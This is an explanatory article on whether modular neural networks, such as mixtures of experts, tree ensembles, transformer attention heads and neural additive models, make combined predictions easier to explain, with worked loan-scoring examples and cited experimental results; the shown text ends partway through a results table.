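# Interpretability of modular neural networks: whether separate local models make a combined prediction easier to explain

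## What is a modular neural network, and why is it expected to be easier to explain?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set by training on examples. A modular neural network splits its work among several smaller networks, called modules, each with its own parameters. A combiner joins the modules' outputs into one prediction. It can be as simple as addition or can itself be a network. Researchers have built modular networks since the late 1980s, at first mainly to make learning faster. Many papers now also argue that these networks are easier to explain because each module computes something simpler than the whole network does.

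*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) distinguishes interpretability from explainability. Interpretability is the extent to which someone can examine and understand a model's inner workings. Explainability is an outside understanding of the model's behaviour, usually gained by relating inputs to outputs after the fact. Modules are expected to help mostly with interpretability, by letting someone look inside the network and find parts that make sense.

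### A loan model with two modules

Suppose a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay. An income module reads an applicant's salary and years in the current job and outputs a number. A debt module reads outstanding loans and missed payments and outputs another. For one applicant the income module gives 1.2 and the debt module gives −0.9. If the combiner adds them, the total is 0.3, and a rule that approves every total above zero approves this loan. What the income module works out from salary and job history is its local computation. (A "local explanation", confusingly, is an account of the prediction for one applicant, whichever parts produced it.)

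The names "income" and "debt" describe the modules' inputs, but whether they also describe what the modules compute depends on the training. End-to-end training adjusts all the parts together until the final answers match the record of who repaid, and that record doesn't determine what either module should output on its own. The lender could instead train the debt module separately to match an existing score of indebtedness, then freeze it before joining it to the rest, and the model's diagram would be the same.

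The outputs can also be combined in a gated sum, where a small network called a gate or router takes the input and sets a weight for each module. Jacobs and Jordan, in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*, used weights that are never negative and add up to one, so with two modules the output is y = g₁y₁ + g₂y₂. If the gate gives our applicant a weight of 0.2 for income and 0.8 for debt, the total becomes −0.48 and the lender declines, although neither module's output has changed. This type of network is called a mixture of experts, and its modules are called experts. In a vote, each module outputs a decision and the combiner either takes the majority or gives some decisions more weight than others.

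Concatenation joins the module outputs into one longer vector, here (1.2, −0.9), which becomes the input to another network. Each module usually contributes several numbers. (A chain in which each module feeds the next is also called sequential concatenation, which is a different use of the word.) Finally, a program can call modules in order. Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, give the example of a question about a picture, "how many objects are right of the blue object?" A Find module locates the blue object, a Transform module shifts attention to its right, and an Answer module counts the objects there.

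### What counts as a module

Reviews differ on what makes a neural network modular. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, call a network modular if its pattern of connections allows it to be divided into subnetworks. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, find no universally accepted definition and note that a module can be a single layer or an entire network inside a larger system. By that broad definition, nearly every network is modular, so the claim that modular networks are easier to explain means little. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, distinguish specialist modules, each with its own function, from a generalist module that a network repeats in many places and whose role depends on its inputs. The hope of labeling each part by its function applies to specialist modules.

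In the loan model, a module is a sub-network with its own parameters whose output is combined with the outputs of others. This definition is structural, so anyone can check it from the diagram. Function is harder to check, and separate sub-networks don't necessarily have separate functions. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether networks keep distinct computations apart by removing parts and watching what changed (ablation). They looked for separation between neurons, between independent subspaces (sets of directions in the joint activity of many neurons) that a rotation reveals, and between subspaces that take a more general linear map to find. Vision models, language models and recurrent networks that showed no separation between neurons often showed clear separation between subspaces, so a network can have separate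 functions without a separate sub-network for each.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known ancestor of current designs is the mixture of experts, which Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues proposed in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (1991). When one network must learn several subtasks, weight changes that help with one subtask worsen performance on another, which slows learning. To address this, they used several expert networks and a gate that assigns each training case to one or a few of them. They called the experts local because each expert's weights are decoupled from the others' and each expert will often handle only a small region of the possible inputs, but neither property implies that a person could say what an expert does.

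Jacobs and colleagues tested their system on telling four vowels apart from two acoustic measurements, using recordings of 75 speakers. Each expert could draw only a straight line between classes. Mixtures of four and eight experts reached the target error after about 1,100 passes through the data, compared with 2,200 to 2,400 for ordinary networks, and all the systems ended with the same accuracy. Different experts handled different pairs of vowels. Jacobs and colleagues said almost nothing about explanation beyond remarking that experts with so few parameters make it possible to draw how the task is divided. The drawing is readable up to a point. One expert separates the first pair of vowels with a single line. The boundary in the other pair curves slightly and is formed from parts of two experts' lines, with the gate choosing between them, so even in this small task a reader who looks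 at one expert sees only part of that boundary.

The 1991 paper also describes a problem with blended outputs. Suppose the right answer is 10, one expert outputs 14, the other outputs 6, and the gate weights them equally. The blend is exactly 10, so a training rule that scores only the blend gives an error of zero, although each expert is off by four. Jacobs and colleagues observed that under such a rule, each expert learns to cancel whatever error the others leave, and many experts end up active on each case. They replaced it with a rule that compares each expert's own output with the right answer and weights the squared errors by the gate, which gives an error of 16 in this example. (Their simulations used a logarithmic variant that trains the best-fitting expert fastest.) They made the change to get experts to specialise, but it also matters for explanation, because an expert's output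 can be read by itself if the expert must produce the whole answer, but not if it only corrects the others' errors.

Jacobs and Jordan explicitly link local methods of approximation to interpretability in one sentence of their companion paper's introduction. They write that these methods need few learning trials and tend to yield "interpretable representations". They were referring to lookup tables, nearest-neighbour algorithms and networks whose units respond to small patches of input. Their own architecture sits between local and global methods, and they allowed each expert to be a global approximator within its region. Their claim about local methods therefore does not automatically apply to it, and they did not test whether it does.

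Later surveys repeated the remark with varying conviction. Amer and Maul say that errors are easier to find and fix in modular systems in general, but warn that splitting a problem into meaningful subproblems is usually difficult, because people poorly understand the problems they give to neural networks. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) lists as an advantage of modularity that "we know the role of each and every component", which is true when designers assigned the roles and the modules perform them as assigned. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) states the idea most directly, saying that modularity lets someone understand a model by analysing its parts separately. Sun and Guyon count interpretability as a benefit only if the designer also divides the task into sub-tasks, so that each module can receive one that people understand. In *Modular Deep Learning* (2023),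 Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues mention interpretability when discussing programming languages and computer hardware, but the main advantages they name for neural networks are transfer between tasks, recombination of skills, and parameter efficiency.

Research papers repeat in passing the claim that modular networks are easier to explain. *One Network Fits All?* (2021) says only that they "may also be more interpretable". *FocusLearn* (2023), which introduces a forecasting model with one small network per input feature, presents the claim as something the field recognised decades ago. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) writes that people can inspect and debug each expert's output independently in a proposed system. The paper's experiment measures how stable a language model's internal features are after a division by subject, not how easily people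 can inspect or debug the outputs. The claim may still be right, but much of its acceptance seems to come from repetition.

### The argument, and the ensembles that speak against it

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the claim has three steps:

1. Each module computes something simpler than the whole network does.
2. A person can name what each module computes.
3. The combination preserves that meaning, so that what a module's output means on its own is also what it contributes to the prediction.

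A module can be separate from the others, simple, meaningful to people, and combined with the others in a simple way, but any of these properties can fail while the rest hold. In a credit-scoring model, the debt module might be separate from the income module but so large that it is as opaque as an undivided model. It might be a simple weighted sum of four inputs that matches no concept a loan officer would recognise. Or it might measure indebtedness, as labelled, but feed another network in which high debt lowers the score of low earners and raises the score of high earners. "More debt lowers the score" would then describe the module correctly but be wrong about the model's predictions for high earners.

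Some designs fix each module's function in advance. *Modular Neural Computer* (2026) starts from a known algorithm and builds one module for each operation, with a controller whose gate values switch the modules on step by step. Each module's name is accurate because the designers chose its function instead of leaving it to be discovered in training. This approach requires already knowing the procedure, which is seldom the case when people turn to neural networks.

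*Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes another version of the claim, "modular transparency", in which each module is a black box and the reader understands the system from the way the modules interact. Its example is a network that processes an image one patch at a time, so that a person can review which patches it used. This can be useful, but it doesn't show what the network inferred from each patch.

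Ensembles, which also combine the outputs of simple models, are the plainest evidence against the general claim. A decision tree classifies a case by a short series of yes-or-no tests, and a person can follow the path. A random forest takes a vote among many such trees. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, note that people in machine learning regard a single tree as interpretable but often treat an ensemble of trees as a black box. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who graded random forests A+ as predictors and F on interpretability. It gives the example of 500 trees, each six tests deep, which amount to 32,000 rules.

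The 32,000 rules are hard to explain partly because there are so many, a problem that a loan model with two modules doesn't have. But a person can also read every test in a single tree and still not know what the tree is for. The trees in a random forest all do the same task, each trained on a different random sample of the data, so none has a distinct job. In boosting, the other common type of ensemble, each tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees, which is the same dependence that Jacobs and colleagues found in blended experts.

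Some ensembles are interpretable. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) showed in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* that an ensemble of shallow trees can be rewritten as a sum of effects, each depending on one or a few features, and read in that form. The reader then understands the regrouped sum, in which the original trees no longer appear as units. Simple parts helped here because the way they were combined allowed regrouping.

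### Clear explanations and true ones

A diagram with a box marked "debt" is easy to follow whether or not the box does what its label suggests. Researchers therefore distinguish two properties of an explanation. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Its example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation comes from a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and produces one for each of a model's decisions. The explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its decisions. When an explanation has legal consequences, as it would for a refused loan, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further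 and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical problem.

*Toward Transparent AI* points out that interpretations are hypotheses, and that very plausible ones often fail simple checks. This is a particular risk for modular networks, because their labels make an interpretation seem plausible before anyone has examined an output.

Hu and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that separately measured how clearly people understand a network's steps and how well they can tell whether its answer is right. They wrote that earlier papers had called modular networks more interpretable without any study of human readers. They compared their own modular network with MAC, a non-modular network that also works in steps and shows where it is attending. Both answered questions about computer-generated pictures of simple objects. Evaluators saw the intermediate steps and rated how clearly they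 understood them on a scale from 1 to 4. Then, with the final answer hidden, they guessed whether the network had answered correctly. Half of the cases shown had correct answers, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Network | Clarity rating (of 4) | Correct guesses about success or failure | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, trained on human-written module sequences | 3.47 | 54.5% (± 6.9) | 96.5% |
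| Modular, trained on answers alone | 3.33 | 62.5% (± 6.7) | 93.0% |
| MAC (not modular) | 2.46 | 56.5% (± 6.9) | 98.9% |

People found both modular versions much clearer than MAC. However, they were worst at predicting the failures of the version they rated clearest, and their accuracy there could be due to chance. They predicted the failures of the other modular version, which was trained on answers alone, better than chance, but the difference from their accuracy on MAC was within measurement uncertainty. Predicting failure tests faithfulness only indirectly, because an accurate account of a network's steps may not reveal that its answer is wrong. Still, Hu and colleagues suspected that the steps shown by the top-rated version were unfaithful, because it may have learned to display the intuitive sequence of modules in its training data while reaching its answers some other way.

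## What happens to the explanation when module outputs are joined?

Knowing what every module computes may not explain the prediction, because the combiner produces it and only some combiners preserve the modules' meaning. Amer and Maul treat integration, the way a designer joins modules into a full network, as a separate design level that every modular network needs. For explanation, a combiner's most important property is whether it only weights and adds the modules' outputs.

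### A linear combiner turns concatenation into a sum

Suppose the income module in the loan model outputs two numbers, z₁ = (2, 1), and the debt module outputs z₂ = (3, 1). The combiner concatenates them and multiplies each number by its own weight. The row of weights W splits into a block W₁ for the income numbers and a block W₂ for the debt numbers, so

W[z₁; z₂] = W₁z₁ + W₂z₂.

With W₁ = (0.5, 0.2) and W₂ = (−0.2, −0.3), the income block gives 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the debt block gives −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. The score is 0.3, the same as when each module output one number and the combiner added them. A linear combiner applied to concatenated outputs adds a separate contribution from each module, so each module's share of the score is exact. Setting the debt module's outputs to zero raises the score by 0.9 whatever the applicant earns.

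The zero from which the shares count is arbitrary, though. Adding 1 to the income share of every applicant and subtracting 1 from every debt share gives 2.2 and −1.9 here, with the same predictions throughout. Training on repayment records can't settle which version is right. It does settle differences between applicants, such as how much more the debt module takes off one score than another, so it is safer to report a share relative to a stated reference, for instance the module's average. (Correlated inputs cause further trouble for the reading of sums, even when the arithmetic is exact.)

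### Attention heads as the known case

The same identity holds inside transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each. In every attention layer, several small units called heads work in parallel, each moving information from some tokens to others. The layer is usually described as stacking the heads' outputs r₁, r₂, … into one long vector and multiplying it by an output matrix. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) split that matrix into one block per head and obtained a sum, W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …, in which every head acts independently. They note that programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster.

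Each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. If only additions and matrix multiplications lie between an attention head and the logits, multiplying the head's output by those matrices gives its contribution to each logit. Researchers call this direct logit attribution.

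Elhage and colleagues did this for toy models with a single layer of attention heads and no other layers. The logits are then the sum of one term for the present token and one term per head. By their summary measure, 10 of 12 heads in one model mainly copied, meaning that when such a head attended to a token, that token became more likely to come next. The sum was still hard to read. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table of one head's effects has 2.5 billion entries, and they compare their understanding of the model to what someone learns by looking at the weights of a giant linear regression. They also warn that a head may have a weight of zero for some pattern only because another head already covers it.

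A module's exact share of the output may not correspond to one job, either. *Beyond Components* (2025) split the computation of a single attention head, numbered 9.6, into independent directions and found that one detects the first token of a sequence, another responds to prominent entities, and a third separates meanings. One job can also be spread across several heads. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trained transformers on artificial sequences driven by several independent hidden factors, for which the correct computation is known mathematically. Training constrained only the heads' combined contribution to each factor. Some heads served one factor, some shared a factor with other heads, and some contributed to several, so individual heads could look uninterpretable even though their sum matched the theory. Knowing how much each head added to such a sum therefore doesn't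 establish what the head did.

### Normalisation and softmax

Real transformers also normalise the stream before each layer and again before computing the final scores. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned weights. Elhage and colleagues point out that everything except the division can be folded into neighbouring matrices, which leaves a single scale factor that multiplies every term. This factor depends on the whole stream, and so on every module that contributed to it.

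In a simplified case, one module outputs (3, 0) and another outputs (0, 4). The combiner adds them to get (3, 4), divides by the length of that vector, which is 5, and adds the two entries. The score is 1.4, with shares of 0.6 for the first module and 0.8 for the second. Without the second module, the vector is (3, 0), its length is 3, and the score is 1. The score drops by 0.4, half of the second module's apparent share. The shares still add up to the score, but they no longer predict how much it will change when someone removes a module.

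Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this gap in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They computed each attention head's share with the scale factor frozen at its recorded value. They then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, normalised again, and recorded the actual change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 sequences, the two figures differed on average by 49% of the size of the actual effect (95% interval, 30% to 66%). The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model, replacing the standard deviations with fixed constants one layer at a time. The discrepancy was zero in that copy and 58% in a control that received the same fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

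Removing normalisation barely reduced accuracy in any of the four GPT-2 sizes, but the altered models were markedly overconfident. This is probably partly because of "confidence neurons", which have large output weights and change all logits by about the same amount. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activity of the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with its average, predictions got worse in the original model but did not change in the one without normalisation. These neurons work by changing the scale of everything else through the division in normalisation, so a list of each component's share of the output would miss their effect.

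The last step in a language model or classifier is usually softmax, which exponentiates each logit and divides by the total to get probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, one of many symmetries listed in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025). A module's contribution to one answer's logit therefore means little until a reader compares it with the module's contributions to the rival answers' logits. A module can make an answer more probable just by lowering the logits of its rivals. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a logit back to the heads that produced it, acknowledges that a method stopping at the logit misses heads that work by suppression.

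The modules' contributions also stop adding up once softmax turns logits into probabilities. If two answers start at even odds and each of two modules adds 2 to the logit of the first, either module alone raises that answer's probability from 0.50 to 0.88, and together they raise it to 0.98. The second module therefore adds only 10 percentage points, though it would add 38 by itself. Walter and Belo (2023) observe in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* that if two treatments don't interact on one scale, they do interact on another. Similarly, the debt module can take 0.9 off the score of every applicant with the same debts, but it takes 20 points off the probability only for those with a particular income.

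### What a non-linear combiner changes

If the combiner is itself a network, its hidden units apply non-linear functions to weighted sums of module outputs. According to *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017), interactions in ordinary networks arise in such units, and later layers pass them on to the output. In a modular network, an interaction is a part of the prediction that depends on two modules jointly.

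To measure it, write f(a, b) for the prediction when module A outputs a and module B outputs b, and choose baseline outputs a₀ and b₀ to stand for "nothing to report". The four-point interaction is

f(a, b) − f(a₀, b) − f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b₀).

The first two terms give the effect of A while B is active, and the last two subtract the effect of A while B is at its baseline. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for two risk factors and call it the interaction contrast, as *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* explains. In a clinical trial of two drugs, the four terms are the response rates of patients who received both drugs, each drug alone, and neither. If the prediction is a sum u(a) + v(b), each value of u and v is added once and subtracted once, so the interaction is zero.

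One possible combiner adds two module outputs, subtracts 4, and replaces any negative result with zero: f = max(0, zA + zB − 4). In this example, module A outputs 2, module B outputs 3, and both have a baseline of 0.

| | B at baseline (0) | B outputs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| **A at baseline (0)** | 0 | 0 |
| **A outputs 2** | 0 | 1 |

The prediction is 1, and the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the whole output is interaction. Someone who removes A sees the prediction fall by 1 and may credit A with all of it, but removing B has the same effect, and the two credits then add up to twice the prediction. Switching on either module alone from the baseline has no effect. Giving each module half the credit is a convention, and it would give the same halves if the outputs were 3.9 and 1.1. Even if both modules had clear names, the question of how much A contributed would have no answer.

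*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) also uses this kind of function, max(0, x₁ + x₂), as an example of one that no sum of one-variable functions can reproduce.

Voting has a related problem because the decision depends only on whether the total number of votes reaches a threshold. If three modules all vote to approve a loan and two votes are enough, removing any one module doesn't change the decision, so a test that removes modules one at a time assigns no credit to any of them.

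The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose the modules' typical outputs are 1.5 and 2.5, and the analyst uses those in place of zeros. The four predictions become 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0, even though the network and the input are the same. Above a total of 4, each extra unit from either module adds one to the prediction, and all four points are now at or above that total. This description is accurate near this input but wrong if the comparison starts from zero. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023), which compares methods of attributing interactions, says only that the appropriate baseline generally depends on the data. For modules, zero can be a poor choice because a module may never output zero.

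A pair's interaction also differs from its joint effect. Tsang and colleagues discuss a review containing the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose "bad" alone lowers the sentiment score by 2, "awful" alone by 3, and both together by 4. The interaction is −4 + 2 + 3 = +1, although the pair lowers the score. They recommend crediting an interacting group with its whole effect relative to the baseline, here −4, and their method merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. In the combiner above, A and B would jointly receive the full 1. That is accurate, but it explains the pair rather than each module. If A interacts with B, B with C, and so on through every module, the merged group is the whole network, and the advantage of having separate modules is lost.

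### Gated sums need two explanations

The prediction of a mixture of experts is g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + …, where the gate weights g and the expert outputs E both depend on the input x. For any one input, a person can read off each term. With the earlier gate weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the income term is 0.24 and the debt term is −0.72, and the lender declines.

The gate, however, can use anything in the application. Suppose it uses age, which neither expert does, and sets both weights to 0.5 for an older applicant with the same income and debts. The terms become 0.60 and −0.45, the total is 0.15, and the lender approves. The debt term has changed by 0.27 even though the debts are the same. Age is the only difference between the two applicants, but a complete and correct account of both experts would not mention it.

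*Interpretable Mixture of Experts* (2022) separates the explanation of each expert from the explanation of how inputs are assigned to experts. If a simple, readable model assigns inputs to simple experts, a person can write the whole prediction as a concise formula. If a deep network assigns them, only the experts remain interpretable, which helps a person understand the group of cases an expert handles but not why a case was assigned to that group. Another variant first routes each input either to an existing black-box model or to the interpretable experts. On a retail forecasting task, about 40% of inputs could go to an interpretable expert without loss of accuracy.

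The form of the experts also affects how easily a combined prediction can be explained. In *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chatterjee, Dey and Bose (2026) combine decision trees, linear classifiers and classifiers with curved boundaries under one gate that assigns probabilities, and report accuracy competitive with random forests. A person can follow a tree's tests to explain a prediction when the gate gives that tree nearly all the weight. But if the gate divides the weight between a tree and a classifier with a curved boundary, neither explains the prediction alone, and drawing each one separately doesn't show how their outputs combine.

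Attention heads are also gated sums, since each head weights the information from earlier tokens by an attention pattern that it computes from the text. Elhage and colleagues hold this gating fixed by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with the recorded patterns. In their attention-only models, without normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens. Recording and fixing the gate weights does the same for a mixture of experts, and if the experts are linear, the frozen model is linear too. The frozen model accurately shows what the experts did with one input under the weights they received. It doesn't show what would have happened with a slightly different input, because the gate might have weighted the experts differently.

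### The numbers inside a module's output have no fixed meaning

A reader may want to know what each of a module's output numbers stands for, as well as the module's total share. In the loan model, the debt module outputs (3, 1), with weights −0.2 and −0.3. Both numbers lower the score, so a reader could take them for two kinds of indebtedness, such as outstanding loans and missed payments.

If the last layer of the debt module instead outputs the sum and the difference of the two numbers, (4, 2), and the combiner's weights become −0.25 and 0.05, the debt share is still −1.0 + 0.1 = −0.9. The two versions agree for every possible applicant, but in the new version the second number raises the score. An explanation of what "the second output of the debt module" does to applicants therefore describes only one of many equivalent ways to write the same model.

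In general, if g is any invertible matrix, then

W₂z₂ = (W₂g⁻¹)(gz₂).

The module outputs gz₂ instead of z₂, and the combiner's new weights undo the change. Zhao and colleagues give the same identity for two adjacent linear layers. The combiner's first step must be a matrix multiplication, as it is in most networks, but later steps can be nonlinear because they receive the same numbers as before. The change keeps the modules separate, because g mixes only the outputs of one module. When the combiner is linear, the debt module's total share therefore stays the same, and only the division of that share among its outputs is arbitrary.

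*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves the corresponding result for attention heads. A head has one matrix that extracts information from tokens and another that writes it to the stream, and the head's behavior determines only their product. Methods that inspect the matrices separately can therefore mislead. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) multiplies the first matrix by a positive number c and divides the second by c, which leaves the head's contribution unchanged. The gradient, which measures how sensitive the training loss is to a weight, is then divided by c for the first matrix and multiplied by c for the second. Using a different c for each head can change a ranking of heads by gradient size, even though the model computes the same function.

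Some designs leave less freedom to change a module's outputs without changing the combined prediction. If a module ends with ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, mixing its outputs with an arbitrary matrix before the ReLU generally can't be corrected afterwards. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) shows that the only changes that can still be corrected are reordering the outputs and multiplying each by a positive number. Each output is therefore well defined enough to study individually, but it may still mean nothing to a person. The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers have this advantage, yet Elhage and colleagues found most of them much harder to form hypotheses about than attention heads.

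If a module outputs a single number, such changes can only rescale the number, shift it or flip its sign. Training the module separately and then freezing it, as the lender could do with the debt module, prevents even these changes.

### Repeated joining mixes the parts again

In the examples so far, the joined outputs go straight to the prediction, but in deeper networks they become the input to more modules. *Modular Networks* (Kirsch, Kunze and Barber, 2018) defines a modular layer as a set of M modules and a controller, or router. The controller selects K of the modules based on the layer's input. Each selected module processes that input, and the layer concatenates or sums their outputs. The result can go to another modular layer with its own controller.

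Suppose a network has two such layers. In the first, module A outputs 2 and module B outputs 3, which sum to 5. In the second, module C computes max(0, h − 4) from the total h, module D outputs 0.5, and the prediction is their sum, 1.5. C and D contribute exactly 1 and 0.5. But C's share is the earlier example of pure interaction, now inside a module, and no one can divide it between A and B. The label "responds when the total exceeds 4" describes C correctly, but readers learn nothing about the applicant from it unless they also know how A and B produced the total.

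Concatenating the outputs of A and B instead of summing them would keep them separate for one more step and let C weight them differently. C would still add the weighted values before applying its non-linear function, so they would interact there. The second controller adds another dependence because its input is the joined output of the first layer. A's output can therefore affect which modules run next, including modules that don't use A's information.

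The number of cases also grows quickly. Kirsch and colleagues count M^(KL) possible selections when a network chooses K of M modules in each of L layers. One of their image classifiers chose two of ten modules in each of five layers, giving ten billion possible selections. A smaller one chose one of three modules in each of six layers, giving 729 possible paths. During its training, groups of images that had begun on scattered paths settled onto common ones. A person might realistically inspect a handful of these common paths, but explaining each module alone would leave out which modules had acted before it.

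Joining modules in depth complicates the otherwise exact sum of head outputs in a transformer, because later heads read a stream that contains the outputs of earlier heads. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes three ways this can matter. An earlier head's output can change a later head's query (Q-composition), the keys that query is matched against (K-composition), or the information the later head moves (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change the attention patterns themselves. V-composition complicates the sum less, because with attention patterns held fixed it only adds one term for each pair of heads. Two layers of 12 heads each give 24 terms for single heads and 144 for pairs.

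In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues found attention heads, called "induction heads", that continue repeated text. Suppose the model has split the name "Potters" into "Pot" and "ters", and "Pot" has just appeared for the second time. An induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Pot" and raises the logit of "ters". It can find that token only because a head in the first layer has marked each token with the identity of the one before it. A list of direct contributions to the logit attributes the increase to the induction head. It may attribute almost none to the first-layer head, because that head's output was used to determine where the induction head attended. Elhage and colleagues write that someone unaware of this interaction, called K-composition, would "totally misunderstand the role" of the earlier head.

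Their own analysis also shows that such links are easy to miss. They first reported that the only significant composition in the model ran through that one first-layer head. According to a later correction, a software bug had caused this result. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### When a module's explanation carries over

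An explanation of one module also correctly explains its part in the prediction if the combiner is linear, the reported quantity is the score before any normalisation or softmax, and no later module takes the joined output as input. The loan model meets these conditions when its combiner sums the module outputs. The lender can then tell an applicant that debts lowered the score by 0.9 relative to a stated reference, and someone who understands the debt module understands that part of the decision completely.

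The same statement can hold for a non-linear combiner over a limited range, as it did for totals above 4, provided the explanation names the range. Whether real inputs stay within that range has to be measured. When modules interact, credit can be assigned only to the interacting set as a whole, which is useful if the set is small. For a gated sum, the explanation must describe the gate as readably as it describes the experts, or be restricted to cases in which the weights don't change.

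To label a module's individual outputs, we need something beyond the final predictions to establish what they mean, such as training the module separately on a known quantity. In a deep network, the explanation has to describe the connections as much as the modules, because it must trace how one module's output reaches the next, including through connections that only affect which modules run or which parts of their input they use.

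## Can a prediction that is a sum of one-feature networks be read term by term?

A neural additive model meets the conditions for a module's explanation to carry over, because its design fixes both what each module reads and how the outputs join. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, gave every input feature its own network and added the outputs:

score = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_K(x_K).

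The model's score is β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), where each xᵢ is one feature, fᵢ is the network that takes it as input, and β is a constant. In a yes-or-no task, a fixed function then turns the score into a probability. The networks are trained together, end to end. Because each network has only one input, the score contains no interactions between features, and anyone can plot each fᵢ against its feature as a curve, which statisticians call a shape function. Adding β to the heights of all the curves at a given input's feature values gives the model's exact score.

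### Reading the curves

Moving a constant from one curve to another leaves the sum unchanged, so Agarwal and colleagues fix the zero of each curve by shifting it until its average over the training data is zero. A height of 0.5 then means that this value of the feature adds 0.5 more to the score than the feature adds on average. They also train many copies of the model, draw one faint line for each, and shade the background darker where there are more training cases. A curve is less reliable where the lines spread apart or the shading is pale.

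One of their models predicts credit scores. The main reasons for one applicant's high score were an average credit history of 235 months and an unused credit limit. An applicant with a low score had 57 credit agreements and still owed 68% of the original amount on instalment loans. The curve for the share of the credit limit in use rises slightly up to about 10% and then falls, so this model favours using a little of the limit over using none.

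The curves can also reveal problems in the data. In a model of deaths in intensive care, the predicted risk dropped sharply when a measure of blood oxygen equalled 332. Most patients had never had this test, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors had often skipped the test because the patient seemed normal in that respect, so the model learned to associate 332 with lower risk. Predicted risk also fell just above blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors start more aggressive treatment at those levels. Agarwal and colleagues stress that the curves show exactly how the model predicts, but not why it learned those shapes or what lowering a patient's blood pressure would do.

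A curve is also interpretable only if its feature is. One of their datasets contains 284,807 card transactions, some of them fraudulent. To protect confidentiality, its publishers replaced every feature except time and amount with anonymous mixtures of the original features. The model's curves for those mixtures are exact and easy to plot, but outsiders can't tell what the mixtures represent.

Curves with many bends are harder to read. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and Rosenberger (2024) asked 57 people about the mental effort of reading such curves, using 144 plots. A simple model could predict the reported effort from the number of peaks and troughs alone. The study did not measure whether people understood the curves correctly. *Shape Arithmetic Expressions* (2024) points out that many papers on additive models tacitly assume that plotting a one-variable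 function is enough to understand it, and that this assumption is sometimes too strong. Agarwal and colleagues designed special hidden units to fit sharp jumps because real data contain them, so a more accurate curve may be harder to read.

### FocusLearn adds a selection step

Additive models can do badly on time series, where a prediction may depend on a long history of many measurements. *FocusLearn* tries to keep the readable sum while using a less readable network to prepare it. Its procedure has five steps:

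1. A recurrent network, which reads a series step by step and carries a memory forward, processes all the features.
2. An attention layer uses the recurrent network's output to compute a weight for each feature, and the ten features with the largest weights are kept.
3. Each selected feature gets its own module, which reads that feature directly from the input rather than from the recurrent network. The feature's attention weight multiplies the starting weights of the module's first layer.
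4. The modules' outputs are added. Training minimises the error of this sum plus the error of a separate prediction from the recurrent and attention parts.
5. After training, the recurrent and attention parts are discarded. Only the sum of ten modules makes predictions.

The paper tests this on four datasets: air pollution in Beijing, daily hearing aid use by 98 people, whether someone's eyes are open, judged from electrodes on the head (EEG), and whether it will rain the next day in Australia. The table gives percentage error, where lower is better, for the first two and accuracy for the others. The LSTM is a recurrent network used alone, and XGBoost is an ensemble of boosted trees.

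| Task | FocusLearn | Neural additive model | LSTM | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution (error) | 0.264 | 0.522 | 0.294 | 0.270 |
| Hearing-aid use (error) | 0.211 | 0.854 | 0.181 | 0.957 |
| Eyes open or closed (accuracy) | 82.0% | 54.3% | 50.0% | 69.6% |
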